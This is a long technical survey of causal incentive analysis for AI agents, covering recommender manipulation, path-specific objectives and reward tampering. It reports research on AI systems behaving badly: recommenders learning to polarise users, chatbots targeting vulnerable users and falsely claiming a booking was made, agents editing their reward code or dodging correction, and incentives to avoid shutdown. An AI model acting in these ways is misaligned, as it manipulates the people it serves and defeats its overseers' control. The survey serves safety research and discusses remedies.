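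Ashurst and colleagues also measured how often models whose graphs admit such an incentive actually have it. They generated random six-node models that met the graph conditions, 1,000 for each kind of scoring rule. The optimal predictor widened the gap by more than 0.01 in 20% of the models with right-or-wrong scoring and in 16% of those with scoring like squared error. Most of the models therefore met the graph conditions without an effect of that size, though the rates may differ in real systems, which aren't random models.

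### When the agent decides more than once

Everything so far applies to a single decision. When an agent makes several decisions, a later one can make information useless for an earlier one. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two closed boxes. The agent chooses a box to open, then scores a point if it correctly reports which box the toss selected. If the agent knows the result of the toss when it reports, it gains nothing from also knowing it when it opens a box.

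Learning the toss early becomes valuable if the first decision also controls what the agent can learn. Suppose each box contains a coin, and after opening one box the agent must report a box and say which way up its coin is. It scores one point if it is right about the coin and another if it reports the box named by the toss. An agent that knows the toss from the start opens the named box and always scores 2. An agent that learns the toss only after opening a box opens the wrong one half the time and then has to guess the coin in the named box, so its best average score is 1.75.

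van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, use a construction of this kind to extend the completeness proof to several decisions. They give each later decision on the relevant paths a task of its own, so that the agent can't get full marks by skipping a step. They then work backwards from the last decision to show that the agent must use the variable in question.

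Their result applies to soluble diagrams, in which the decisions can be ordered so that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing what rules it followed earlier. A diagram is always soluble if the agent remembers all its past observations and decisions. Carey explains in his thesis that solubility requires less than this, because the agent may forget things that don't matter for choosing an optimal policy.

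The test for a soluble diagram repeats the single-decision test:

1. Choose an information link and check whether it is nonrequisite for its decision, counting only the utility nodes downstream of that decision.
2. If it is, erase it.
3. Check the remaining links again, since erasing one link can make another nonrequisite.
4. Stop when every remaining link is requisite.

The order of removal doesn't affect the result. The graph admits value of information for a chance node at a decision if and only if the link between them remains. Van Merwijk and colleagues apply the test to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), where only the human knows the shared reward. They find that the human's actions can have value of information for the agent, consistent with the original claim that the agent has an incentive to learn from the human. They also report adding the test to PyCID, although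 its package page still lists the single-decision limit.

The theorem doesn't cover the value of remembering a past decision. For example, an agent that scores a point whenever its two choices match can plan to choose "left" both times, so it doesn't need to remember the first choice. But the graph test doesn't rule out that remembering it is useful. The theorem also covers only value of information, and van Merwijk and colleagues left response incentives with several decisions to future work.

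In an insoluble diagram, the agent may forget things that matter. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives an example in which an agent observes a coin and then makes two decisions. When it makes the second, it has forgotten the coin and observes only its first decision, but it scores a point if its second decision matches the coin. It can always score the point by using its first decision to record the coin. If it couldn't observe its first decision, it would average 0.5. The best rule for the second decision depends on the rule the agent used for the first, which is why the diagram is insoluble.

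Notes like this complicate the proof. At an earlier decision, the agent might work out the answer from several observations and pass it on, so that it doesn't need the observation under study at a later decision. Carey and colleagues prevent this by making the hidden variable too large to fit in the note. For example, the variable has two bits and the note has only one.

The strongest known test for insoluble diagrams, from a 2020 paper by Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim, is sound, but nobody has proved it complete. It rules out value of information only when several conditions hold. Carey and colleagues show that one of these conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs. In this class, every decision affects the outcome, and every observation provides information about the outcome that the agent's other observations and decisions don't supply, even together with any decisions that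 can be worked out from them. For any such graph, each observation is material in at least one model.

It is still unknown whether the remaining conditions are necessary, and Carey and colleagues describe graphs that could lead to a proof that the test is incomplete. For an agent with limited memory, an analyst can therefore rely on the test when it rules out value of information, but an observation that the test doesn't rule out may still be useless in every model with that graph.

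## Working out what an agent will try to control

The content recommender's posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. To find out whether the recommender has reason to change those opinions, we need to work out how many of its clicks depend on changing them.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the literature. Suppose all users start out alike, so the recommender can ignore its model of them, and it shows each user either a polarising post or a neutral one. A polarising post makes the user's opinions extreme with probability 0.6, and a neutral post does so with probability 0.1. Otherwise the user stays moderate. The user then clicks at these rates:

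| | Extreme user | Moderate user |
|---|---|---|
| Polarising post | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Neutral post | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The polarising post gets $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$ clicks on average, and the neutral post gets $0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.48$, so the optimal policy is to show the polarising post.

### What it would pay to control

The value of control of a variable is how much the best attainable utility would rise if the agent could choose how that variable is set. If the recommender could make every user's opinions extreme, it would show the polarising post and earn 0.90. It could not do better than that, so the value of control of opinions is $0.90 - 0.66 = 0.24$. In general, the value of control of $X$ is

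$$\max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) - \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M})$$

Here $g^X$ replaces the function that normally determines $X$, $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ is the model with that replacement, and $\mathcal{V}^*$ is again the best expected utility. The replacement can use only the inputs $X$ already has.

Decision analysts had defined this quantity by 1986, but their only graph test was that $X$ must have a directed path to a utility node. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues gave a sharper test:

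1. Take the minimal reduction of the diagram, as in the test for a response incentive.
2. Look for a directed path from $X$ to a utility node in the remaining graph.

The graph admits value of control for $X$ if and only if there is such a path.

The fitness tracker shows why the first step matters. Suppose a system observes the step count and the distance estimate and recommends how many calories the user should eat, with the user's fitness as its utility. The distance estimate has a path to fitness through the recommendation, so it passes the older test. But it gives the system no information beyond the step count, so the analyst erases its link to the recommendation, which removes the path.

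The step count has value of control because a more accurate count would lead to better recommendations. The system would therefore benefit from upgrading the tracker's firmware, even though changing the count does not itself make the user fitter. Everitt and colleagues distinguish this control for information from direct control, such as making the user exercise more.

Information and control are sometimes equally valuable. In Carey's example, a player scores a point for correctly guessing how a coin has landed. Either seeing the coin or being able to set it would raise the player's average score from 0.5 to 1. In other cases, only one of them is useful. Dirty gym clothes are evidence that the user has exercised, but dirtying them in some other way would not improve the user's fitness. Conversely, if the system already knows the tracker's firmware, learning how skilled the designer was gives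 it no further information, but a more skilled designer could have made a better tracker.

In the recommender's diagram, the only information link is requisite, so the analyst removes no links. The graph admits value of control for every variable except the decision: the original opinions, the model of them, the influenced opinions and the clicks. According to the diagram, though, the recommender can't affect the original opinions or the model.

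### Why the 2019 definition was too broad

The 2019 paper called positive value of control an intervention incentive. By that definition, the chess program had an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and Carey and colleagues objected to this case. If no available move can make the opponent resign at once, the value of a resignation doesn't help predict which move the program will play.

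Value of control is still useful for spotting where a diagram may be missing a path. Everitt and colleagues compare a variable that the agent can't affect to gravity, which we might wish were weaker but can't change. But a diagram only approximates the real system, so the agent may be able to affect more than the diagram shows. For example, certain sequences of moves in Super Mario make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to get a high reward without finishing the game. If a variable has value of control but no path from the decision, the analyst should check that no such path exists in reality.

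### Control as a means to utility

To predict what an agent will do, we need to know which variables are both useful for it to control and possible for it to affect. Suppose the recommender shows a user the polarising post, but the user has the opinions they would have had after the neutral post. The chance that the user is extreme is then 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the post gets $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.36$ clicks. It actually gets 0.66, so 0.30 of those clicks come from its effect on opinions. Without that effect, the neutral post would be the better choice, because it gets 0.48 clicks.

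The 0.36 is the average of a nested counterfactual, like the mark in the lecture example that combined an offline lecture with the attendance of an online one. To calculate the counterfactual, we first find $X_d$, the value that $X$ would take under an alternative decision $d$. We then fix $X$ at that value and let the agent's actual decision affect everything else as usual. The resulting total utility is $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, while $\mathcal{U}$ is the total utility without this change.

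A variable $X$ has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some possible observation $\mathbf{pa}^D$ and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq 0$$

The 2020 paper explicitly requires an alternative decision, while the 2021 paper leaves this implicit. In the recommender, the alternative is the neutral post, and the average difference is 0.30.

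In an introduction for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the definition by imagining two copies of the agent's decision. The first affects the world only through $X$, and the second affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, $X$ has an instrumental control incentive. In the recommender, the first copy would choose the post that shapes the user's opinions, and the second would choose the post the user sees when deciding whether to click. With the second copy set to "polarising", changing the first from "neutral" to "polarising" raises the return from 0.36 to 0.66.

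The graph test is simpler than the one for value of control. A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$:

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

The recommender's diagram has only one decision, and a path that starts there can't return to it, so the analyst doesn't have to erase any information links. The influenced opinions and the clicks pass the test. The original opinions and the model of them fail it, because no path leads to them from the posts.

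The proof that the test is sound has two cases. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from $X$ to a utility node, changing $X$ can't affect utility. In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ equals $\mathcal{U}$, so there is no incentive.

To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and each variable on the path copies the one before it. All other variables are 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead takes the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility is 0, so $X$ has the incentive.

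This kind of incentive formalises the idea of an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else. For example, AI safety researchers have argued that many different goals would give an advanced system reason to acquire computing resources or avoid being shut down. Such an incentive does not show that the agent intends the effect, because intent is a stricter condition.

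### Costs and opposite effects

The definition requires only that the effect through $X$ makes a difference, so the agent may be preventing a change instead of causing one. Suppose extreme users click on the polarising post at a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.9. That post now earns 0.42, so the recommender does better with the neutral post, which still earns 0.48. If the neutral post had the same effect on opinions as the polarising post, it would earn only 0.38. Opinions therefore still have an instrumental control incentive, but now the recommender benefits from keeping its users moderate.

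The agent's best decision can even affect $X$ in a way that lowers its score. In the lecture example, putting the lecture online raises the average mark to 72 even though fewer students attend. If attendance stayed at its offline level, the online lecture would produce an average of 80. Attendance therefore has an instrumental control incentive, although the lecturer's best decision lowers it. An analyst who finds such an incentive still has to work out whether the agent will raise or lower the variable, and whether that change helps its score.

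### Several decisions

The definition covers a single decision, but an agent's earlier choices can create or remove an incentive at a later one. In Carey's example, a combination lock opens only if the agent enters 9 twice, and the agent scores a point for opening it. If the agent enters 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the second digit. If it enters 8 first, the lock will stay shut whatever the second digit is, so it has no such incentive.

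Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a particular decision. It may be present under every optimal policy, at least one optimal policy, every policy, or at least one policy, optimal or not. The incentive on the second digit is present under every optimal policy, but not under every policy. To rule out all four at once, the analyst can treat the agent's other decisions as chance nodes and apply the single-decision test.

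*MONA* (2025) uses the test in this way to compare two methods of training an agent that acts over many steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can affect the reward at its own step and at every later step. In MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), the objective for each action contains only an immediate reward and an approval score. An ordinary agent's diagram has paths from an action through all later states and rewards, so it admits instrumental control incentives on all of them. A MONA agent's diagram has paths only through the current state, the immediate reward and the approval score, which rules out such incentives on anything later.

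### From a possible incentive to an actual one

The theorem in *MONA* lists the incentives that each agent "has", but the proof establishes only which incentives the diagrams admit. This shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states, but not that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state, because some of those states might not affect its reward.

The recommender's graph is compatible with very different incentives. The table below compares the original numbers with two other sets of illustrative click rates, while posts affect opinions exactly as before:

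| | Original numbers | Weak effect of opinions | No effect of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on polarising post, extreme users | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| Clicks on polarising post, moderate users | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| Clicks on neutral post, extreme users | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clicks on neutral post, moderate users | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average return of polarising post | 0.66 | 0.606 | 0.70 |
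| Part of that return due to changed opinions | 0.30 | 0.005 | 0 |

The graph test gives the same result for all three models, although the last has no instrumental control incentive on opinions. The middle model has one, but it's tiny, and the recommender would choose the polarising post even without it.

Carey notes that nobody has established how often incentives are present when a graph admits them. He suggests that a proof might resemble the existing d-separation result that two variables with an open path between them are dependent in almost all models. But even a proof that incentives are nearly always present would not distinguish an incentive worth 0.005 clicks from one worth 0.30.

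In 2021, Everitt and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't help compare the strengths of different incentives. This is a serious limitation for a designer who must decide which risks to address first. Carey makes a similar criticism in his thesis, arguing that safety may depend on exactly how one variable responds to another. He recommends that future work start from a particular safety problem and use the incentive tests where they help, instead of developing new incentive concepts and then looking for uses for them.

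A designer can't always measure an incentive's strength from data either. In the original example, at least half of all users would become extreme after the polarising post but stay moderate after the neutral one. In ordinary use, the site collects no data on how these users respond to the polarising post while still moderate. The figure of 0.36 is calculated as if they would click on it as often as users who stay moderate after seeing it. This follows from the model's assumption that its sources of randomness are independent, but it could be false if easily influenced people also tend to click more.

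Sometimes data on an agent's behaviour can't show whether an instrumental control incentive exists. Carey gives the example of a decision $D$, either 0 or 1, and a variable $W$ that always copies it. The utility might be $W + D$ or $2D$. Every policy produces the same outcomes in both cases, but $W$ has an instrumental control incentive only in the first. To distinguish them, someone would have to change $W$ separately from $D$ or know how the utility is computed.

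### Side effects

When opinions have no effect on clicks, the recommender has no instrumental reason to change them. It still shows the polarising post because that post gets more clicks from everyone. As a result, 60% of its users still become extreme, which is as bad for someone worried about polarisation as the outcome in the original example. Carey and his co-authors added impact incentives to the framework to cover both side effects like this and effects that serve the agent's goal.

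An impact incentive compares optimal behaviour with a baseline policy $\pi'$, such as always showing the neutral post. The analyst also chooses a measure of distance, $\delta$, and a threshold, $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\delta\left(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon), W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\right)\right] > c$$

for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the exogenous variables. $W^{\pi}$ is the value of $W$ under the optimal policy, and $W^{\pi'}$ is its value under the baseline. (The thesis limits $W$ to variables that are not downstream of the decision, but this seems to be a slip, since its own graph test requires the opposite.)

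Suppose the distance is 1 if a user's opinions differ under the two policies and 0 if they are the same. The polarising post makes 60% of users extreme and the neutral post 10%, so at least half the users must have different opinions under the two policies. The average distance is therefore at least 0.5, and there is an impact incentive at a threshold of, say, 0.4. This holds for all three sets of click rates.

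A graph admits an impact incentive on $W$ if and only if both $W$ and some utility node are downstream of the decision. If the decision can't affect $W$, no policy can change it. If the decision can't affect utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so optimal behaviour doesn't require changing $W$.

Unlike the test for instrumental control, this test doesn't require a path from $W$ to utility. For example, suppose the posts also affect how well users sleep, but sleep has no effect on clicks. The graph then admits an impact incentive on sleep but no instrumental control incentive. It admits neither incentive on the original opinions, because the posts can't affect them.

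A decision almost always affects its own utility node, since otherwise there would be no reason to analyse it, so the impact test lists nearly everything the decision can affect. To find which of these effects matter, the analyst must choose a baseline and a measure of distance and calculate the effects. The answer can change with the baseline. If the site already shows every user the polarising post and the analyst takes that as the baseline, the optimal policy has no impact.

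Impact incentives can still reveal harm that an analysis of instrumental incentives misses. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of a control incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose that anger makes users click more and that the same posts make them both angry and extreme. A recommender with an incentive to make users angry would then choose the posts that make them extreme, even if their opinions had no effect on clicks.

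The result can also depend on what the analyst treats as the agent. In Q-learning, a program learns to estimate how much reward each decision will bring in a given state, and makes the decision with the highest estimate. Carey considers a Q-learning program whose decision affects the next state, which affects the reward. If the analyst draws the whole program as an agent that maximises reward, the next state lies on the path from the decision to utility, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on it.

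The analyst could instead draw only the part of the program that picks the decision with the highest estimate. The estimate is then the utility, and it depends only on the current state and the decision. The next state no longer lies on a path to utility, so the graph admits only an impact incentive on it. But the program hasn't changed, and its effect on the next state may be just as closely tuned to the reward.

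Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in actor-critic systems, in which an actor component chooses actions to get a high score from a critic component. The critic learns to predict the real reward, so the actor behaves as though trying to control the state of the world, even though the state isn't on the path from its action to its score. In his Q-learning example, Carey found that drawing the estimator as a second agent doesn't change the result of the path test. The estimates lead the program to control the next state because training has fitted them to the reward, and neither diagram has a path representing this training.

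## Changing an objective so that it does not reward manipulation

The illustrative recommender shows the polarising post only because making users' opinions more extreme gains 0.30 clicks. The designers can't stop posts from affecting opinions, but they can choose what to reward. They could reward the clicks that a model of the user predicts, or score each post as if it had no effect on the user's opinions.

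### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. This removes the instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. The recommender is still rewarded for showing posts the user would like, because these raise the predicted clicks.

All users in the example start out moderate. A model of these original users predicts 0.3 clicks for the polarising post and 0.5 for the neutral one, so the recommender shows the neutral post.

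Kenton and colleagues warn that developers commonly train such a model on past user data. In the example, those data would show a click rate of 0.66 for polarising posts and 0.48 for neutral ones, so a model that fits them perfectly gives the recommender the same incentive to polarise users as real clicks do. To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues suggest predicting how many clicks each post would receive if the site offered it individually. That requires data on users whom earlier posts haven't influenced, which an established site may not have.

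A frozen model also goes out of date. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the site. A recommender using the old model would keep showing this user little political content. Retraining on recent clicks would fix that, but those clicks also reflect how earlier posts affected the user. If the recommender's objective includes future predicted clicks, the recommender then has an incentive to influence opinions again.

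The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a large video recommender that moved in the opposite direction, towards learning from real user feedback. The first version of OneRec learned from a reward model, which it could exploit by finding outputs that scored well without pleasing users. Real feedback reduced that risk. In online tests, real feedback raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for the reward model. The difference is small, but it gives a company a commercial reason to keep the path through real users that Everitt and colleagues want to remove.

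### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans worked outside the Causal Incentives Working Group, though they thank its members for comments. They use causal influence diagrams to study recommenders that plan over many recommendations. These recommenders usually base their decisions on a record of the user's past clicks. A diagram that contains only this record omits the user's interests.

They illustrate the omission with two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, whereas Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's interests, which earlier recommendations may have changed. Adding it reveals the path

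$$\text{recommendation} \to \text{later interests} \to \text{later clicks} \to \text{reward}$$

Kasirzadeh and Evans call the manipulation of users along this path "user tampering". User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can increase its expected reward by changing the user's interests. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations didn't affect the user's later interests. User tampering differs from tampering with the reward process itself because it changes only the user, not the rule that turns clicks into reward.

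Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning program on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, to see whether a learning algorithm would exploit user tampering. In each episode, the program made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. In the simulation, posts from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side. This rule was based on studies of real social media users but greatly simplified.

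With left-wing users, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing posts for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrist users, whom it could not polarise, mostly received posts that matched their original preferences. The program used the same strategies with four users who had not been part of the training.

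The program gained little from manipulation. A simple policy that chose at random for the first third of the episode, then stuck with the most successful source, earned a similar total reward. Its random phase would also have polarised some users by accident. Yet the program learned the manipulative strategy each time it was retrained, so even a small incentive can determine what a system learns. The simulation can't show how much real platforms would gain from polarising people, because its designers decided how users would react.

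### Path-specific objectives

Freezing a model of the user is one way to ignore the effect of posts on opinions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method that also allows opinions to change over time.

"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls part of the world "delicate" if it is both "subtle", meaning that designers can't easily specify a reward for it, and "manipulable", meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Political opinions meet both conditions, because designers may have no ethical way to rank them and a system that set out to change them could do a lot of damage. Market prices can also be delicate, since a trading system that deliberately moved them might be breaking the law.

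A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action that don't pass through the delicate state. For the recommender, the steps are:

1. Mark the delicate state, $Z$, in the diagram. Here it is the user's influenced opinions.
2. Choose a default action, $\bar a$, such as showing the neutral post. If the agent will act again later, also assume a policy, $\pi$, for those later actions.
3. Work out $Z_{\bar a}$, the value that the delicate state would have had after the default action.
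4. For each possible action $a$, calculate the utility with the delicate state held at $Z_{\bar a}$, while $a$ affects everything else as usual.
5. Train the agent to maximise the average of this score.

In symbols, the score is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}(\varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a setting of the exogenous variables and $G'$ is the diagram without the arrows that carry the agent's influence into $Z$. The two sides may differ by a constant, but it is the same for every action and so doesn't affect the choice.

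With the neutral post as the default, 10% of users have extreme opinions whichever post the agent considers. The polarising post then scores 0.36, as calculated earlier, and the neutral post still scores 0.48. The agent therefore shows the neutral post, which gets 0.18 fewer clicks than the polarising post would.

An agent trained this way behaves optimally for $G'$, which has no path from its decision to the user's opinions. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive on those opinions, even though its posts still affect them in reality. Farquhar and colleagues interpret this to mean that the agent doesn't intend to influence the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) supports this interpretation by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility.

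Several earlier proposals are special cases of this method. A frozen preference model corresponds to holding opinions at their original value. Similarly, *Human Control* (2023) describes a way to make an agent ignore its influence on whether people shut it down.

### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea in a small puzzle where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent that calculates its score as if the person stayed on the path takes the long path instead.

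The path-specific agent still responds if the person ends up in the river for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path. Its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. They also calculated a score that subtracted 11 for each push, on which the ordinary agent got −1, the path-specific agent got 1, and the version with random actions got 0.9.

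For a test closer to a real recommender, Farquhar and colleagues used an existing simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks learned to predict which articles users would click on, and the simulation periodically replaced the worst-scoring networks with copies of the best. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who clicked used the site more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty to the site, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty through good recommendations.

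They changed the scores that determined which networks survived, using three baselines for preferences: their original values, the values they would have reached under random recommendations, and a simple forecast of how they would change. All three reduced the drift in preferences over 100 runs, with little loss of accuracy. The random-recommendation baseline worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

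Preferences still drifted. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because users always became more interested in what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they showed the same topics more often.

### Who chooses the baseline

The agent's choice can depend entirely on the baseline. The table below applies four baselines to the illustrative recommender:

| Baseline for opinions | Extreme users in the baseline | Score of polarising post | Score of neutral post | Agent shows |
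|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | 0% | 0.30 | 0.50 | Neutral |
| Always the neutral post | 10% | 0.36 | 0.48 | Neutral |
| Either post at random | 35% | 0.51 | 0.43 | Polarising |
| Always the polarising post | 60% | 0.66 | 0.38 | Polarising |

The agent has no incentive to control opinions in any of these cases. But if more than a quarter of users are extreme in the baseline, the agent shows the polarising post, and 60% of real users become extreme. A company that chose its current recommendations as the baseline could therefore remove the incentive without changing what users see. Farquhar and colleagues recommend basing the forecast on a trustworthy default policy, but someone must still decide which policy is trustworthy.

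If the baseline depends on the action being evaluated, even indirectly, the incentive to manipulate returns. Inaccuracy of other kinds does not restore the incentive, but it may lead the agent to choose worse actions. It is hard to avoid because, beyond a single time step, no experiment can measure the effects that the formula requires. Designers can calculate these effects in a simulation or make further assumptions about how the real system works.

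The designer also has to label the right variables as delicate. If the extra clicks come from anger, as in the earlier proxy example, and the designer labels only opinions as delicate, holding opinions fixed does not change the score. The polarising post still scores 0.66, so the agent shows it.

Labelling too much as delicate is also a problem, because it removes rewards for acceptable influence. A recommender that introduces people to chess might reasonably be rewarded when they come to enjoy it and watch more chess videos, but it gets no credit for this if the designer treats all interests as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to protect a complicated ethical decision, and they note that beliefs and other psychological states are also hard to observe.

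### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its ordinary behaviour doesn't harm the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues call a state "stable" if it can withstand these unintended effects. They compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already encounter many competing influences, but they have no general way to prove stability.

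In the version of the recommender where opinions do not affect clicks, holding opinions at a baseline changes neither post's score. The agent therefore still chooses the polarising post, and 60% of users become extreme.

Small accidental effects can also build up. Suppose the click rates are the original ones, and the designer resets the baseline to each user's current opinions before every round. The agent shows moderate users neutral posts, but each round makes 10% of the remaining moderate users extreme. If nobody becomes moderate again, about 65% of users are extreme after ten rounds. The agent then shows those users polarising posts, which they click on 90% of the time, much as the agent in the puzzle takes the short path once the person is in the river.

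*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) proposes a broader definition of incentive, the "influence incentive", which also counts influence that the causal incentives framework would treat as an accidental side effect. This definition better matches what a user experiences, but a path-specific objective can't remove every influence incentive.

### Language models trained on user feedback

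Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would receive a heart emoji, then included its predictions in the chatbot's reward. In live tests, heart reactions rose by 9.7% with a low weight on this reward and by 28% with a higher weight. Greater weight also reduced helpfulness, and optimising too hard for hearts led the chatbot to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

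This design resembles the predicted-clicks remedy, but the predictor was trained on reactions to real conversations, including up to ten earlier turns. Its predictions can therefore include the effects of earlier messages on the user. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between its scores and changes in real reactions across ten versions of the chatbot. Preventing manipulation, however, requires predicting how users would have reacted without the chatbot's influence.

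In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful responses. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, a model learned to identify them and encourage harmful behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

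Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on this behaviour, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In one task, a booking tool failed and the model learned to claim it had made the booking. With filtering, it stopped lying and instead tried to talk the user out of the trip. Both fixes left the user's rating as the reward, so the model could still gain from influencing the user. Williams and colleagues didn't test a path-specific objective, but they doubt that it or other existing proposals would be enough without unrealistic assumptions.

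Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often failed to detect the changes in these models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests for manipulation more directly, in experiments with people in the US, the UK and India. It separately measures how often a model uses manipulative techniques and how much the model changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Developers could use both measures to see whether a new objective reduces manipulation, accidental influence or neither.

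A path-specific objective is hard to apply to a chatbot because it helps people largely by changing what they believe. If the designer holds all of a user's beliefs at a baseline, the objective does not reward the chatbot for telling the user something true and useful.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a narrower path, in which a chatbot earns a good rating by making the user too optimistic about what will happen next. The method simulates the outcome of the user's decision and shows it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so false promises can't improve the simulated outcome. The chatbot can still earn a better rating by helping the user make a better decision.

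They tested this with 200 people who used a shopping chatbot to find products that met given requirements. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given after a simulated outcome, with both sets of ratings coming from a language model instead of human evaluators. Participants initially rated the two versions about equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After they learned whether their purchases met the requirements, the average rating was 2.65 for the first version and 3.71 for the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return their purchases, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second.

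The method protects users from false expectations, but it assumes that their preferences stay the same. A chatbot that persuaded someone to want a more expensive television could still get a good rating after the purchase, because the person would judge the outcome by the preferences the chatbot had given them.

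## Changing an agent so that it does not tamper with its reward

A chatbot that persuades someone to want a more expensive television changes the person who gives the rating. An agent could also interfere with the process that turns events into reward, such as by editing the program that computes its score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) calls this reward tampering. It weakens or breaks the link between the reward an agent observes and the task its designers intended.

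Reward hacking is a broader term for getting a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. The Coast Runners agent that kept collecting power-ups hacked its reward without tampering, because the game's scoring worked as programmed.

### Three places to tamper

A typical reward process has a reward function, a program that turns information about the world into a number. People may give feedback that trains or corrects this function, and sensors supply its inputs. An agent could interfere with any of these.

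In the diagrams, $S_t$, $A_t$ and $R_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$. The node $\Theta^R_t$ is the reward function's current setting, $D_t$ is the feedback, $O_t$ is what the sensors show, and $\Theta^O_t$ is how the sensors reflect the world.

| What the agent changes | Path that creates the incentive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function | $A_1 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | An agent edits the code that computes its score |
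| The feedback that trains it | $A_1 \to D_2 \to \Theta^R_2 \to R_2$ | An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update |
| The function's inputs | $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$ | A self-driving car exploits a GPS bug to appear to be at its destination |

Everitt and colleagues treat feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering, because both change the reward function, and their basic diagram has no separate node for feedback. Designers want the agent to earn reward along a different path, $A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$, by changing the world as the task requires.

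Tampering and legitimate correction look the same in the graph, since both change $\Theta^R_2$. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering relative to what the designers take for granted, for example that the agent won't edit the reward function's code or avoid the person who corrects the function.

The main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function at first rewards rocks. The reward function is corrected if the agent passes the user, but the agent can also change the value of rocks or diamonds by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent that learns the optimal policy makes both valuable and then collects both.

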